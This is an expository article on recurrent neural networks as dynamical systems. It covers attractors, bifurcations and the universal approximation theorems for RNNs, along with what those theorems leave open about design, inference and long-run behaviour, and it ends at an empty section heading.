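# Universal approximation by recurrent neural networks, and the difficulty of designing and reverse-engineering their dynamics

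## Recurrent networks as dynamical systems, and three separate problems

A recurrent neural network is a set of simple computing units whose activity depends on their own activity a moment before and on outside input. Engineers have used these networks for speech recognition, translation and robot control, and neuroscientists use them to model brain circuits. Feedback from past activity makes the network a dynamical system, which Khona and Fiete (2021) define in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* as a set of variables and all the rules that determine how they change over time.

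Since about 1990, mathematicians have proved that recurrent networks with enough units can approximate almost any such system as closely as one likes, at least for a limited time. These proofs are of little help in designing a network with a particular behaviour or working out how an existing one works.

### The network equations

In discrete time, where the clock moves in steps, the usual equation is

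h(t+1) = tanh(W h(t) + U x(t) + b).

Here h(t) is a list of the activities of the n units at step t. The matrix W holds the recurrent weights, and its entry in row i and column j is the strength of unit j's effect on unit i. The list x(t) is the input at step t, the matrix U holds the weights from the input to the units, and b is a list of biases, one constant added to each unit's input. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to between −1 and 1. It is applied to each unit separately and has a slope of 1 at zero. Without a nonlinear function such as tanh, the network would be linear, and in the absence of input its activity could do little more than decay, grow or oscillate.

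The list h(t) is the state of the network. In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) define a state as the variables that, together with the present input, determine the future without the full past history. Everything the network retains of earlier inputs must therefore be in the n numbers of h(t). The state can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per unit. A feedforward network passes its input once through a series of layers and carries no state from one input to the next, so Al Mubasher and Awad class it as static.

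Models of the brain more often use continuous time. In the usual notation x now stands for the state and u for the input, and the equation becomes

τ dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x) + U u + b.

The left side is the rate of change of the state multiplied by a time constant τ, which sets how fast the units respond. The term −x is a leak that pulls every unit back towards zero, and the remaining terms counteract it. Some authors put the weights inside the S-shaped function. Beer (2021), in *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, notes that a change of variables turns one version into the other, and Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, make the same point about discrete time. Advancing the continuous equation in steps of length τ gives the discrete network, because the leak then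 cancels the old state exactly.

When the input is constant, the continuous equation assigns a direction and a speed of movement to every point in the state space. This assignment is called the vector field. A trajectory is the path the state follows through the field from a given starting point.

### One unit with feedback

Most of the vocabulary is already at work in a network of one unit, with no input, no bias and τ = 1:

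dx/dt = −x + w tanh(x).

The state is one number x, and the only weight, w, sets how strongly the unit excites itself. A fixed point is a state that the dynamics leave unchanged, so here it is a solution of x = w tanh(x). Zero is always a solution, and whether there are others depends on w.

When w is between 0 and 1 and x is positive, tanh(x) is smaller than x, so the feedback is weaker than the leak and x falls. By the same reasoning, x rises when it is negative. Every trajectory therefore converges to 0, the only fixed point, and 0 is stable, meaning that nearby states return to it. When w is 2, the feedback near 0 is about twice as strong as the leak, because tanh(x) is almost equal to x there, so any small disturbance grows. The growth stops because tanh levels off at 1 while the leak keeps increasing. The two balance at x ≈ 1.915 and, by symmetry, at x ≈ −1.915. Both of these fixed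 points are stable, and 0 is now unstable.

The slope of the right-hand side at the fixed point, −1 + w(1 − tanh²(x)), determines how fast a small disturbance grows or shrinks. At x = 0 the slope is w − 1.

| Weight w | Rate at 0 | Other fixed points | Rate at the other fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | none | – |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | none | – |
| 1.1 | +0.1 | ±0.553 | −0.18 |
| 2 | +1 | ±1.915 | −0.83 |

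A negative rate means that the disturbance dies away. With w = 0.9 it does so slowly, over about ten units of time, and leaves no trace of where the unit started. With w = 1.1, a unit that starts on the positive side settles at 0.553 and stays there, so this modest increase in w lets the unit store the sign of its starting value.

The unit stores one bit, the sign of its starting state, and an input can rewrite that bit. Suppose we add a constant input u to the equation with w = 2. As u increases from zero, the lower stable state and the unstable state between the two stable ones move towards each other, and at u ≈ 0.533 they meet and vanish. Beyond that value only the upper stable state remains, so a unit that was resting at −1.915 moves up towards it. If the input stops after the unit's state has passed zero, the state still rises to +1.915.

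Real neurons may do something similar. Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020), in *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, model a neuron's internal current as V − α tanh(V), where V is the voltage. This is the one-unit equation with its sign reversed. The parameter α represents the density of certain ion channels, and above α = 1 the neuron has two stable voltages. Vecoven and colleagues used the same transition to build artificial units whose self-feedback can move above or below the critical value as the input changes.

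### Stability, attractors and bifurcations in larger networks

In a network of n units, a disturbance can point in many directions, so a single slope cannot show whether it will grow or shrink. That requires the Jacobian, the n × n matrix of partial derivatives of the update rule. Its entry in row i and column j measures how the rate of change of unit i depends on the state of unit j. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, derive this matrix for the continuous-time network with τ = 1. In the present notation, its diagonal entries are −1 + W<sub>ii</sub> tanh′(x<sub>i</sub>) and its other entries are W<sub>ij</sub> tanh′(x<sub>j</sub>), where tanh′ is the slope of tanh. The eigenvalues of the matrix are the growth rates of independent patterns of disturbance. If all of them have negative real parts, the fixed point is stable. If some patterns grow while others shrink, the fixed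 point is a saddle, which often sits on the border between states that end in different places.

Discrete time needs a different, stricter test for stability. The two forms share their fixed points, but a discrete-time fixed point is stable when the eigenvalues of its update matrix have magnitude below 1 (*Learning fixed points of recurrent neural networks by reparameterizing the network model*, 2023). For example, a single unit that inhibits itself with w = −2 has a rate of −3 at zero in continuous time, so it settles there quickly. In discrete time, the rule x(t+1) = −2 tanh(x(t)) overshoots at every step, and the unit ends up alternating indefinitely between +1.915 and −1.915.

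That endless flipping is an attractor, although neither of its two states is a fixed point. Khona and Fiete define an attractor as the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. It may be a stable fixed point, a limit cycle that the state circulates around, or a chaotic set on which tiny differences grow until prediction fails. A network can have several attractors, and each one's basin of attraction is the set of states that lead to it. At w = 2 the single unit has two basins, the positive numbers and the negative numbers. Basins matter in practice only if inputs can drive the state into them, so *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (2021) counts only the attractors that a given batch of input sequences can reach.

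Two stable states can store a yes or a no, but an angle or a position needs a continuous attractor, which is an unbroken line, ring or surface of fixed points. In *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) give an example with two units that inhibit each other with weight −1 and each receive a constant input of 1. The units use a threshold function, which passes positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each unit settles at 1 minus the activity of the other, so every pair of non-negative activities that add up to 1 is a fixed point. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian are −2 and 0, so a disturbance that pushes the state off the line dies away, while one along the line persists and the network holds the new value. No single point on the line is therefore stable in the sense used so far. Some works, among them *A Differential Manifold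 Perspective and Universality Analysis of Continuous Attractors* (2025), use a weaker definition that only requires states to stay near a fixed point, which every point on the line satisfies.

Small changes to the weights can remove the zero eigenvalue. If both weights change from −1 to −0.9, the eigenvalues become −1.9 and −0.1, and the line collapses to one stable state in which both units are equally active. If they change to −1.1, the middle of the line becomes a saddle and the only stable states are the two ends, where one unit is silent. Ságodi and colleagues point out that the state still falls quickly onto something close to the old line and then drifts along it slowly, so the stored value survives for a while.

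This is a bifurcation, a change in the number, type or stability of fixed points or cycles as a parameter crosses a critical value. The single unit has one at w = 1, where it goes from one stable state to two. This symmetrical split is called a pitchfork bifurcation, and it occurs only when the unit has no bias. Beer lists two bifurcations that networks without special symmetry typically undergo when one parameter varies. In a saddle-node bifurcation, a pair of fixed points appears or disappears, as happened above when the input reached 0.533. In a Hopf bifurcation, which needs at least two units, a fixed point changes stability and a limit cycle appears or disappears.

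### Existence, design and inference

The unit with w = 2 shows that a recurrent network can store one bit indefinitely. The more general question is whether, for any desired dynamics, there is a network that produces them exactly or as closely as one likes, and the answer is largely yes. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) traces this result from a proof by Schäfer and Zimmermann for discrete-time networks to later work on continuous-time ones.

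Design is the problem of finding the weights. This is easy for one unit, since any w above 1 will do. The difficulty grows quickly with size, because n units have n² weights and n biases. Beer charted what a single neuron does for every combination of weight and bias. Two neurons already have six parameters, and some of the boundaries between kinds of behaviour are roots of a sixth-degree polynomial, which in general can be found only numerically. A hundred units have 10,100 parameters, and nobody can find the right setting from a formula of this kind.

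Proving that a suitable network exists does not make it easier to find. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the classical theorem for feedforward networks leaves open how many neurons a given accuracy requires, how to find good parameters, and whether gradient descent, the standard training method, will ever reach them. In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) proved that training can fail even when a best-fitting network exists. They considered feedforward networks of fixed size that sort points into two classes, and training algorithms that can read the coordinates of the training points to any number of digits but never exactly, much as a real computer works with rounded numbers. For every such algorithm, there are training sets on which a best-fitting network exists but the algorithm misses that network's outputs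 by a fixed margin, with probability arbitrarily close to one half. These training sets are contrived, and the theorem is not evidence that ordinary recurrent tasks are beyond reach, but it does rule out any general argument that a network can be computed because it exists.

Vecoven and colleagues met a more ordinary version of the problem when they trained networks to read 600 random numbers and then output the first. Networks of gated recurrent units, a standard design in which learned gates control how much of the old state survives each step, finished with a mean squared error of 0.99, about the same as always outputting zero. The researchers then trained such networks on sequences of zeros with a single random number somewhere among them, sometimes near the end, so that some examples required only a short memory. These networks had an error of about 0.04 on the original test. The same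 architecture could therefore nearly solve the task, but training on the task itself had failed to find the weights to do so.

In inference, the weights are known and the problem is to determine what dynamics they produce. Khona and Fiete call this the "forward" problem, and they call design, the step from desired attractors to weights, the "inverse" problem. A universality theorem does not help with inference, because it guarantees only that some suitable network exists, while inference concerns a particular network. Knowing that this network closely approximates a familiar system is not enough either. For example, the vector fields of single units with w = 0.999 and w = 1.001 never differ by more than 0.002, but the first unit has one stable state and the second has two, at about ±0.055. *Rigorously Characterizing Dynamics with Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that the kind of approximation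 the theorem provides does not generally identify the dynamics of the system being approximated.

Solving the design problem may not solve the inference problem either. People who build a network around a known mechanism know how it works, at least in outline. But training, as Sussillo and Barak stress, specifies what the network should do and leaves open how. We could train the single unit to report, after 20 units of time, whether it started at +0.5 or −0.5. A weight of 2 works, since the state moves to +1.915 or −1.915 and stays there. A weight of 0.99 also works, because the state shrinks only to about +0.2 or −0.2 in that time and its sign is still easy to read. After 1,000 units of time, a weight of 2 would still give the right answer, but with a weight of 0.99 the state would have shrunk to less than 0.00001 in magnitude.

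## The proof that some network follows any smooth system for a finite time (1989–1993)

A vector field is a function of the state, so any method for approximating functions can also approximate vector fields. The remaining steps are to turn the approximate field into a recurrent network and to work out how far the network's trajectories deviate from the original ones. Funahashi and Nakamura (1992) did both for continuous-time networks in *Neural Networks, Approximation Theory, and Dynamical Systems*, and a journal version of their proof followed in 1993.

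### One hidden layer is enough for any continuous function

A feedforward network with one hidden layer computes

A s(Bx + θ).

Here x is a list of n inputs, and the matrix B holds the weights from the inputs to N hidden units. The list θ holds one bias per hidden unit. The function s is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function such as tanh, and the matrix A holds the weights from the hidden units to the outputs.

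Three proofs of the basic theorem appeared in 1989. One was by Funahashi, one by Cybenko in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, and one by Hornik, Stinchcombe and White in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators*. The theorem concerns continuous functions on a compact set, meaning a set that is closed and bounded, like a cube with its faces included. For any such function and any tolerance, there are an N and weights A, B and θ that keep the network's output within the tolerance of the function's value at every point of the set. Hornik (1991) showed that s doesn't have to be S-shaped and can be any continuous, bounded function that is not constant.

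For a single input, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *Some Recent Results on Computing With "Neural Nets"*, approximate the target function by a staircase and then replace each step with one very steep sigmoid. Finer stairs give a closer fit but use more hidden units.

Cybenko's proof for many inputs is less direct. It starts by assuming that networks cannot approximate some continuous function on the cube to arbitrary accuracy. A standard result of functional analysis then implies that the points of the cube can be given positive and negative weights, not all zero, for which the weighted outputs of every possible sigmoid unit sum to zero. Very steep sigmoids are almost equal to 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other, so the weights on each side of every plane must also sum to zero. Cybenko shows that this can happen only if the weights are zero everywhere, which is a contradiction.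 The proof gives no method for finding a network's weights, and it puts no limit on how many units are necessary or how large the network's weights must be.

Weights can grow without limit even when the number of units stays fixed. Funahashi and Nakamura mention the product xy of two inputs, which four hidden units can approximate arbitrarily closely, although no four-unit network is the best approximation. One such construction uses the identity 4xy = (x + y)² − (x − y)² and obtains each square from the slight curvature of two sigmoids over a small range of width δ. The error shrinks in proportion to δ² while the output weights grow in proportion to 1/δ², so any network built this way can be improved by making its weights larger.

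### The statement for dynamical systems

The recurrent networks of Funahashi and Nakamura obey the equation

du/dt = −u/τ + W s(u),

where u is the state of all the units. There is no input and no bias. Only the leak is divided by τ here, so a large τ means a weak leak and does not slow the rest of the dynamics. Some units count as output units and the others as hidden units.

Let dx/dt = F(x) be a system with n variables, where F has continuous partial derivatives, and suppose that every trajectory starting in a compact set K exists up to a finite time T. Then, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a recurrent network with n output units and some number N of hidden units that can approximate all of these trajectories. For each trajectory x(t), the network has an initial state from which the states of its output units stay within ε of x(t) from time 0 to T.

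The same network works for every starting point in K, with a different initial state for each trajectory. The theorem requires only that the target system be smooth, so it applies to a damped pendulum, an oscillator with a limit cycle and a chaotic weather model.

Funahashi and Nakamura use this theorem to prove a second one, that the output units can also trace any continuous curve for a finite time. The curve can even cross itself, as a figure of eight does, although a trajectory of an autonomous system (one whose rule depends only on the present state) cannot pass through the same point in two different directions. They add time as an extra coordinate, which turns the figure of eight into a curve that never crosses itself, and then build a vector field around that curve.

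### From a feedforward network to a recurrent one

The proof begins by fitting a feedforward network to the vector field, so that A s(Bx + θ) is close to F(x). The fit must hold on a region slightly larger than the one the true trajectories occupy, because the approximate trajectories may stray outside it. Adding a leak gives the system

dx/dt = −x/τ + A s(Bx + θ).

If τ is large, the leak is weak and this system still has nearly the right vector field. But s acts here on mixtures of the variables with biases added, whereas in the recurrent network it acts on the state of each unit separately, so the system does not yet have the network's form.

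Funahashi and Nakamura therefore give each mixture a unit of its own. They set h = Bx + θ, a list of N numbers, and differentiate it:

dh/dt = B dx/dt = −Bx/τ + BA s(h) = −h/τ + BA s(h) + θ/τ.

The last step uses Bx = h − θ. The right-hand side now depends on h alone, and it has the form of the network equation except for the constant θ/τ. Since the network has no biases, the proof simply drops this constant, which is small when τ is large. What remains is a recurrent network:

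dx/dt = −x/τ + A s(h),
dh/dt = −h/τ + BA s(h).

Its weight matrix W consists of four blocks.

| | From output units | From hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| To output units | 0 | A |
| To hidden units | 0 | BA |

The initial state is the given x(0) for the output units and Bx(0) + θ for the hidden units.

All the feedback is among the hidden units. The output units accumulate signals from the hidden units and send none to any other unit. The block BA has N² entries, but the 2nN entries of A and B determine all of them. With two variables and 30 hidden units, 120 numbers determine 900 recurrent weights. The recurrent input BA s(h) can move the hidden state only in the n directions given by the columns of B, however many hidden units there are. Such a network is now called low-rank because its connection matrix is a sum of a few outer products.

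### How far the trajectories can drift apart

A small error in the vector field can become a large error in the state. The relevant property of F is its Lipschitz constant L, a number such that the rates of change at two states never differ by more than L times the distance between the states. Let e be the largest difference between the true field and the approximate one, and start both systems at the same state. The gap between them then grows for two reasons. The two fields differ by up to e at any given state, and the true field itself differs between the two states by up to L times the gap. The gap after time t is therefore at most

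(e/L)(exp(Lt) − 1).

Funahashi and Nakamura allot half of the tolerance ε to the dropped constant θ/τ and divide the other half equally between the leak and the error of the feedforward fit. Trischler and D'Eleuterio (2015), in *Synthesis of recurrent neural networks for dynamical system simulation*, write the resulting condition on the fit as

largest field error < εL / (4(exp(LT) − 1)).

The exponential makes this condition much stricter as T grows. For L = 1 and ε = 0.01, it allows the following errors:

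| Time T | Allowed field error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015 |
| 5 | 0.000017 |
| 10 | 0.00000011 |
| 20 | 0.000000000005 |

No better bound is possible if only L is known about the system. Under dx/dt = x, which has L = 1, states move apart exponentially, and adding a constant error e to the field produces a gap of exactly e(exp(t) − 1). The system dx/dt = −x also has L = 1, but the same error produces a gap of e(1 − exp(−t)), which never exceeds e. A field error of 0.01 is then harmless at any T, although the general condition for T = 10 would require an error about 88,000 times smaller. The Lipschitz constant measures how strongly the field varies from state to state, but not whether trajectories converge or separate.

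This helps to explain why networks often do far better in practice than the bound suggests. Trischler and D'Eleuterio, who turned the proof into an algorithm, built a network with 30 hidden units for a two-variable system with a limit cycle. Its largest field error was 0.0013, and over 40 units of time its trajectories strayed from the true ones by at most about 0.013. For this system L is at least 1, so the bound on the trajectory error is at least about 600 trillion. Small errors matter more in chaotic systems, where nearby trajectories do separate exponentially. A 60-unit network for the Lorenz system, a simplified model of atmospheric convection, reproduced the butterfly-shaped attractor, but the timing of its movements departed from the original.

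### The biases fade from the network's state

The finished network contains no biases, yet the feedforward fit depended on them. They survive only in the initial state of the hidden units. Subtracting B times the equation for x from the equation for h cancels the terms in A and leaves

d(h − Bx)/dt = −(h − Bx)/τ.

Since h − Bx equals θ at the start, it equals θ exp(−t/τ) at time t. The output units therefore follow

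dx/dt = −x/τ + A s(Bx + θ exp(−t/τ)),

which is the fitted system with biases that shrink towards zero. After a time much longer than τ they have gone. With s = tanh, the remaining field is −x/τ + A tanh(Bx), which is always zero at the origin and always has opposite values at x and −x. Most target systems have no such symmetry.

The one-variable target dx/dt = tanh(1 − x) shows the effect. It has a single fixed point, at x = 1, and every trajectory converges to it. A feedforward network with one hidden unit represents this field exactly, with A = 1, B = −1 and θ = 1. The corresponding recurrent network has two units, whose states, x and h, sum to exp(−t/τ). The hidden state h soon falls almost to zero, leaving x almost equal to exp(−t/τ). Suppose τ is 1,000 and x starts at 0. At t = 10, x is about 0.990, within 0.01 of the target. By t = 1,000 it has fallen to 0.37, and by t = 5,000 to less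 than 0.01, approaching the network's only fixed point, at zero.

A larger τ postpones the decline but does not prevent it. For T = 10 and ε = 0.01, the proof's condition would require a τ of more than 10<sup>14</sup> in this example, although 1,000 is enough.

Trischler and D'Eleuterio observed the start of this process. With τ set to a million, they predicted that the hidden state of their networks would drift away from Bx + θ at a constant rate equal to the length of θ divided by τ. For a network with two stable fixed points, they predicted a rate of 4.7756 × 10<sup>−6</sup> per unit of time and measured 4.7757 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. This constant drift is the early part of the exponential decay. They also lowered τ and found that limit cycles turned into inward spirals once τ was around 10,000. They attribute this to the stronger leak, but lowering τ also makes the biases fade faster, which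 may contribute.

The same calculation shows that a disturbance can make the network stop following the target even before T. The network follows the target only when h and Bx differ by the right amount, and after a disturbance only the slow decay at rate 1/τ restores that difference. In the example, if something pushes the output from 1 to 1.5, the target system returns to 1 within a few units of time. With τ = 1,000, the network's output stays close to 1.5 for a long time, because its hidden unit receives no signal from the output unit and so does not react. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only undisturbed trajectories from correctly prepared initial states.

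Biases are easy to preserve if the network equation allows them. A constant input of θ/τ to the hidden units keeps h − Bx equal to θ forever. Siegelmann and Sontag, whose networks have no leak, preserve the biases by adding a unit with a constant state that supplies them to the other units. Their guarantee still covers only compact sets and finite times, because errors in the field can accumulate. The fading of the biases is therefore only one reason why Funahashi and Nakamura's theorem holds only up to a finite T.

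### Systems with inputs

Funahashi and Nakamura treated systems that run without outside influence, but a network that models a motor or a chemical plant must respond to control signals. In 1992, Siegelmann and Sontag sketched a proof for systems with inputs and credited variations of the result to others' earlier work. Chow and Li (2000), in *Modeling of continuous time dynamical systems with input by recurrent neural networks*, extended Funahashi and Nakamura's embedding to systems of the form dx/dt = F(x, u), where u is the input.

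Li and Liang (2001), in *Proof of the Approximation Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the argument in full. The feedforward network now receives both the state and the input, so it has the form A s(B₁x + B₂u + θ). The hidden state is still B₁x + θ, and the input enters separately, inside the sigmoid:

dh/dt = −αh + B₁A s(h + B₂u),

where α takes the place of 1/τ. Had they included B₂u in the definition of h, its derivative would have contained the rate of change of the input, which the network does not receive. The result holds for any input that stays within a given compact set.

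Li and Liang also handle the leak better. They fit the feedforward network to F(x, u) + αx, so the leak cancels the extra term and no longer distorts the field. They still need a small α to make the hidden units' lack of biases harmless. With biases, this construction would work with a leak of any strength.

The rules governing some systems change over time, as when a circuit's components age. Li, Ho and Chow (2005), in *Approximation of Dynamical Time-Variant Systems by Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, handle such systems by treating time as a state variable that increases at a rate of 1, which reduces the problem to the one already solved for fixed rules. *Liquid Time-constant Recurrent Neural Networks as Universal Approximators* (2018) extends the finite-time theorem to a later design in which each unit's time constant varies with the signals it receives.

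### Discrete time

In discrete time there is no derivative to take, and the construction becomes simpler. Schäfer and Zimmermann (2006), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Are Universal Approximators*, consider a target with an update rule x(t+1) = g(x(t), u(t)) and an output y(t) = k(x(t)). They approximate g by a feedforward network V s(Wx + Bu − θ) and take the activities of its hidden layer as the new state, r. The old state is then approximately Vr, and substituting this into the hidden layer gives

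r(t+1) = s(WV r(t) + B u(t) − θ).

This is an ordinary recurrent network with weight matrix WV, which corresponds to the block BA in continuous time. It has no leak to compensate for and no bias to drop, so the substitution itself adds no error.

The target's output k may be any continuous function of the state, but the network's output must be a weighted sum of its units' activities. Schäfer and Zimmermann therefore apply the feedforward theorem again and add a second group of units that compute the terms of this sum. As a result, the network's state may have many more dimensions than the target's.

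They state the theorem for every measurable update rule g, including rules with sudden jumps, but the proof as written establishes it only for continuous g. The proof requires a feedforward network that is close to g at every point of a compact set, and the 1989 theorem provides one only when g is continuous. For rules with jumps, the 1989 theorem guarantees closeness only outside a set of small probability, and a trajectory may pass through that set.

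Schäfer and Zimmermann also rely on a finite T, though they give no explicit error bound. *A Brief Survey on the Approximation Theory for Sequence Modelling* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains why these proofs are similar. Over a bounded time it is enough to approximate the function that drives the dynamics, so the proofs can rely mostly on theorems about feedforward networks. This may not be enough over unbounded time, because the dynamics can magnify the error without limit.

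### What the theorem leaves open

Funahashi and Nakamura call their result an existence theorem. Its most obvious omission is the number of hidden units. Li and colleagues note this omission and argue that longer time intervals generally need more units. Jiang and colleagues distinguish such theorems from rate estimates, which bound the error achievable with a given number of units, and found fewer rate estimates for recurrent networks. In some estimates for sufficiently regular targets, the error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of units. If the error in fitting the vector field fell at that rate, reducing it from 0.0015 to 0.00000011, as the condition above requires when T goes from 1 to 10, would take about 160 million times as many hidden units. Since the condition is often far stricter than necessary, this figure does not predict how many units a real network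 needs, and the theorem is of little help in estimating that number.

The theorem also does not supply the weights. If F is known as a formula, one can compute its values at many states and train a feedforward network on them. But often F is unknown and only some of the system's variables have been recorded, and the theorem gives no method for that case. Li and colleagues had to search for the weights even in a small test, where they wanted a network of five units to follow a target for one unit of time. The target had two variables and rules that changed over time. They judged gradient descent alone not viable, so they first used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombined and mutated 140 candidate solutions, and then refined the result by gradient descent. The network matched the target closely.

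The solution is also far from unique. Reordering the hidden units changes the weight matrix but not the behaviour of the output units. With s = tanh, reversing the sign of a hidden unit's state and of all its incoming and outgoing weights has the same effect. For ten hidden units, these two operations generally produce about 3.7 billion different weight matrices with identical outputs. Other networks differ by more than reordering and sign changes. Funahashi and Nakamura remark that very weak connections from the output units to the hidden units, absent from their construction, would not invalidate the theorem. Kimura (2002) examined when different continuous-time networks describe the same dynamical system. Two networks with the same behaviour therefore need not have similar weights.

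The theorem does not constrain the network after time T. Two networks can both satisfy it and then settle at different fixed points, or one can settle while the other oscillates. Siegelmann and Sontag warned in 1992 that approximation for a finite time leaves out many interesting features of the dynamics, and attractors are among those features. Some results cover unlimited time, including a recent one by Bishop for systems with random inputs, but they need different arguments.

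## What the guarantee says about long-run behaviour and computing power (from 1991)

The simplest memory for a continuous value is a unit with dx/dt = 0. Every state is a fixed point, so the unit can hold any value forever. Suppose a network approximates this system by dx/dt = −0.001x. For states between −1 and 1, the two vector fields differ by at most 0.001. A state that starts at 1 has fallen to 0.990 by time 10, an error of 1%. By time 10,000 it has fallen to 0.00005, so the stored value is effectively lost.

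The finite-time theorem allows such a network because it holds only up to a chosen time T. A longer T requires slower decay, but any decay rate above zero replaces the line of fixed points with a single attractor at x = 0.

### Structural stability

Some systems are less sensitive than others to errors in their vector field. A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to its vector field preserves the arrangement of fixed points, cycles and connecting trajectories, up to a continuous distortion of the state space. The single unit with w = 2 has this property. A slightly different weight or a small bias moves its three fixed points but removes none of them. The perfect memory is not structurally stable, and neither is the unit with w = 1, which is exactly at a bifurcation.

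A small change here means one that is small in both the field's values and its slopes. The system dx/dt = −x is structurally stable and has one fixed point. Adding the term 0.01 sin(1000x) changes the field by at most 0.01, but it changes the slope at zero from −1 to +9. The new system has seven fixed points, four of them stable, all within 0.009 of zero. The 1989 approximation theorem limits only the error in the values, so a network that meets its error bound can still have this kind of ripple. Hornik's 1991 paper gives conditions under which networks of smooth units can match a function's derivatives too. A network that keeps its biases and matches a structurally stable system closely enough in both values and slopes will therefore have the same attractors, at least in a region that trajectories do not leave.

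How closely a network must approximate the target to match its long-run behaviour depends on the target, and someone with only recordings of it cannot look this up. If the target is not structurally stable, no degree of closeness guarantees a match.

### What remains of a continuous attractor

Almost any change to the weights destroys a continuous attractor. Ságodi and colleagues perturbed a published model of the fruit fly's sense of direction, in which six neurons store an angle on a ring of fixed points. Small random changes to the weights replaced the ring with 2 to 12 separate fixed points. The state still moved quickly to a closed loop near the old ring and then moved slowly along it.

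Ságodi and colleagues explain this with a theorem of Fenichel's about manifolds, which are smooth curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional counterparts. The theorem applies to a closed and bounded continuous attractor of a smooth system, provided that disturbances that push the state off the attractor die out at rates above some fixed positive minimum. If the vector field changes by a small enough amount ε, a manifold of the same shape remains close to the old attractor. Nearby states still converge to it, and a trajectory that starts on it stays on it, though it may leave through an edge. The speed along the manifold is at most roughly proportional to ε, so it is called a slow manifold.

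If the two units that inhibit each other in the earlier example have weights of −0.99, a disturbance off the line fades in about half a unit of time, while the stored value takes about 100 units to decay.

Averaged over all stored values, the memory error at time t is at most t times the greatest speed on the manifold. For the decaying unit at the start of this section, this bound is a realistic 0.01 at time 10. By time 10,000 it is 10, which is useless because the error cannot exceed 1. Ságodi and colleagues also prove a converse. If the greatest speed on an attracting slow manifold is η, a change of at most η to the vector field is enough to turn the manifold into a true continuous attractor.

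Long-run behaviour depends on details that the bound does not cover. A perturbed ring either breaks into alternating stable fixed points and saddles or becomes a limit cycle. Ságodi and colleagues trained networks of 64 to 256 units to track an angle. Networks with similar errors at 256 steps, the length of the training task, could have very different errors later. Where the ring had broken up, each stored angle drifted to a stable fixed point, and the average final error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points. On a limit cycle, the angle keeps moving, and the error can reach half a turn.

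### Guarantees without a time limit

A recurrent network can approximate a target system over unlimited time if the system removes errors faster than they accumulate. In the master's thesis *Universal Approximation of Input-Output Maps and Dynamical Systems by Neural Network Architectures*, Hanson (2020) assumes that the target is incrementally stable, meaning that any two trajectories under the same input converge. An error made at one moment therefore shrinks over time.

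Let g(s) be the largest factor by which a tiny disturbance can have changed after a time s, and let b be the area under g from zero to infinity. If the true and approximate fields differ by at most e, the gap between their trajectories never exceeds

b e.

Hanson's theorem requires b to be finite, and its bound replaces the earlier one, which grew exponentially with time. For dx/dt = −x, g(s) is exp(−s) and b is 1, so the error never exceeds e, as the previous section found by direct calculation. For dx/dt = −0.001x, b is 1,000, and keeping the error below 0.01 requires a field error below 0.00001. For the perfect memory, disturbances never shrink, so b is infinite. The convergence need not be exponential, since g(s) = 1/(s + 1)² also gives b = 1.

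This assumption excludes much of what makes recurrent networks useful as memories, because two trajectories in different basins never meet, and two states on a continuous attractor stay the same distance apart. The theorem can still apply to part of such a system. When the unit with w = 2 starts above x = 1, it converges to 1.915, and the gap between two such trajectories shrinks at a rate of at least 0.16. A network can therefore approximate the unit's trajectories for all time within that region. But the theorem doesn't cover an input that switches the unit from one stable state to the other.

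Fading memory is a closely related assumption about inputs. It means that two input sequences that have been close in the recent past always produce close outputs, with older differences counting for less. *Universal Time-Uniform Trajectory Approximation for Random Dynamical Systems with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bishop, 2022) reviews results that use such conditions to show that echo state networks can approximate systems over unlimited time. Most of the weights in these networks are random, and training adjusts only the output weights.

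Systems with fading memory can, however, be approximated without recurrence. Hanson proved that a feedforward network that receives only the last m inputs can match any such system in discrete time, for all time and to any accuracy, as long as the inputs are bounded and the system's rules do not change. The required m depends on the accuracy. For example, in the system x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t), with inputs between −1 and 1, all inputs before the most recent 66 together contribute less than 0.01 to the state, so 66 inputs are enough for that accuracy. Siegelmann and Sontag remarked in 1992 that fading memory would make global approximation possible. They doubted that this would be very useful, because stability is often the goal in control engineering and cannot be assumed.

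Bishop weakens the stability assumption for systems with random inputs. Trajectories have to converge exponentially on average, but individual steps may push them apart. In one example, the system chooses at random between two maps of the plane. Each map stretches one axis by a factor of 10/9 and halves the other, so neither always brings states closer together, but over two steps the average distance between two states falls by more than a tenth. The theorem also requires the inputs to be stationary (their statistics do not change over time), but unlike Hanson's, it allows states and inputs of unlimited size.

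Bishop later tested networks that estimate a hidden, randomly varying number from noisy measurements, in *Time-Uniform Universal Approximation and Recurrent Neural Networks*. The number at each step was 0.98 times its previous value plus noise. After the networks were trained on sequences of only 20 steps, their error did not grow over 2,000 steps. Bishop then raised the factor to 1.001, so that the hidden number tended to grow. A network could still work well for the length of its training sequences, but its error eventually started to grow. The ideal estimator is contractive in both cases, so the assumption that the second case violated was stationarity.

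Garzon and Botelho (1999), in *Dynamical approximation by recurrent neural networks*, proved that finite networks can approximate every continuous system in discrete time through all iterations, with no stability assumption, when the task is to follow given exact orbits. The result no longer holds when the orbits contain noise, for example because a computer rounds the units' activities. Under noise, networks can still approximate large families of systems, including chaotic ones, but Garzon and Botelho left open exactly which systems these are.

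### A Turing machine in a finite network

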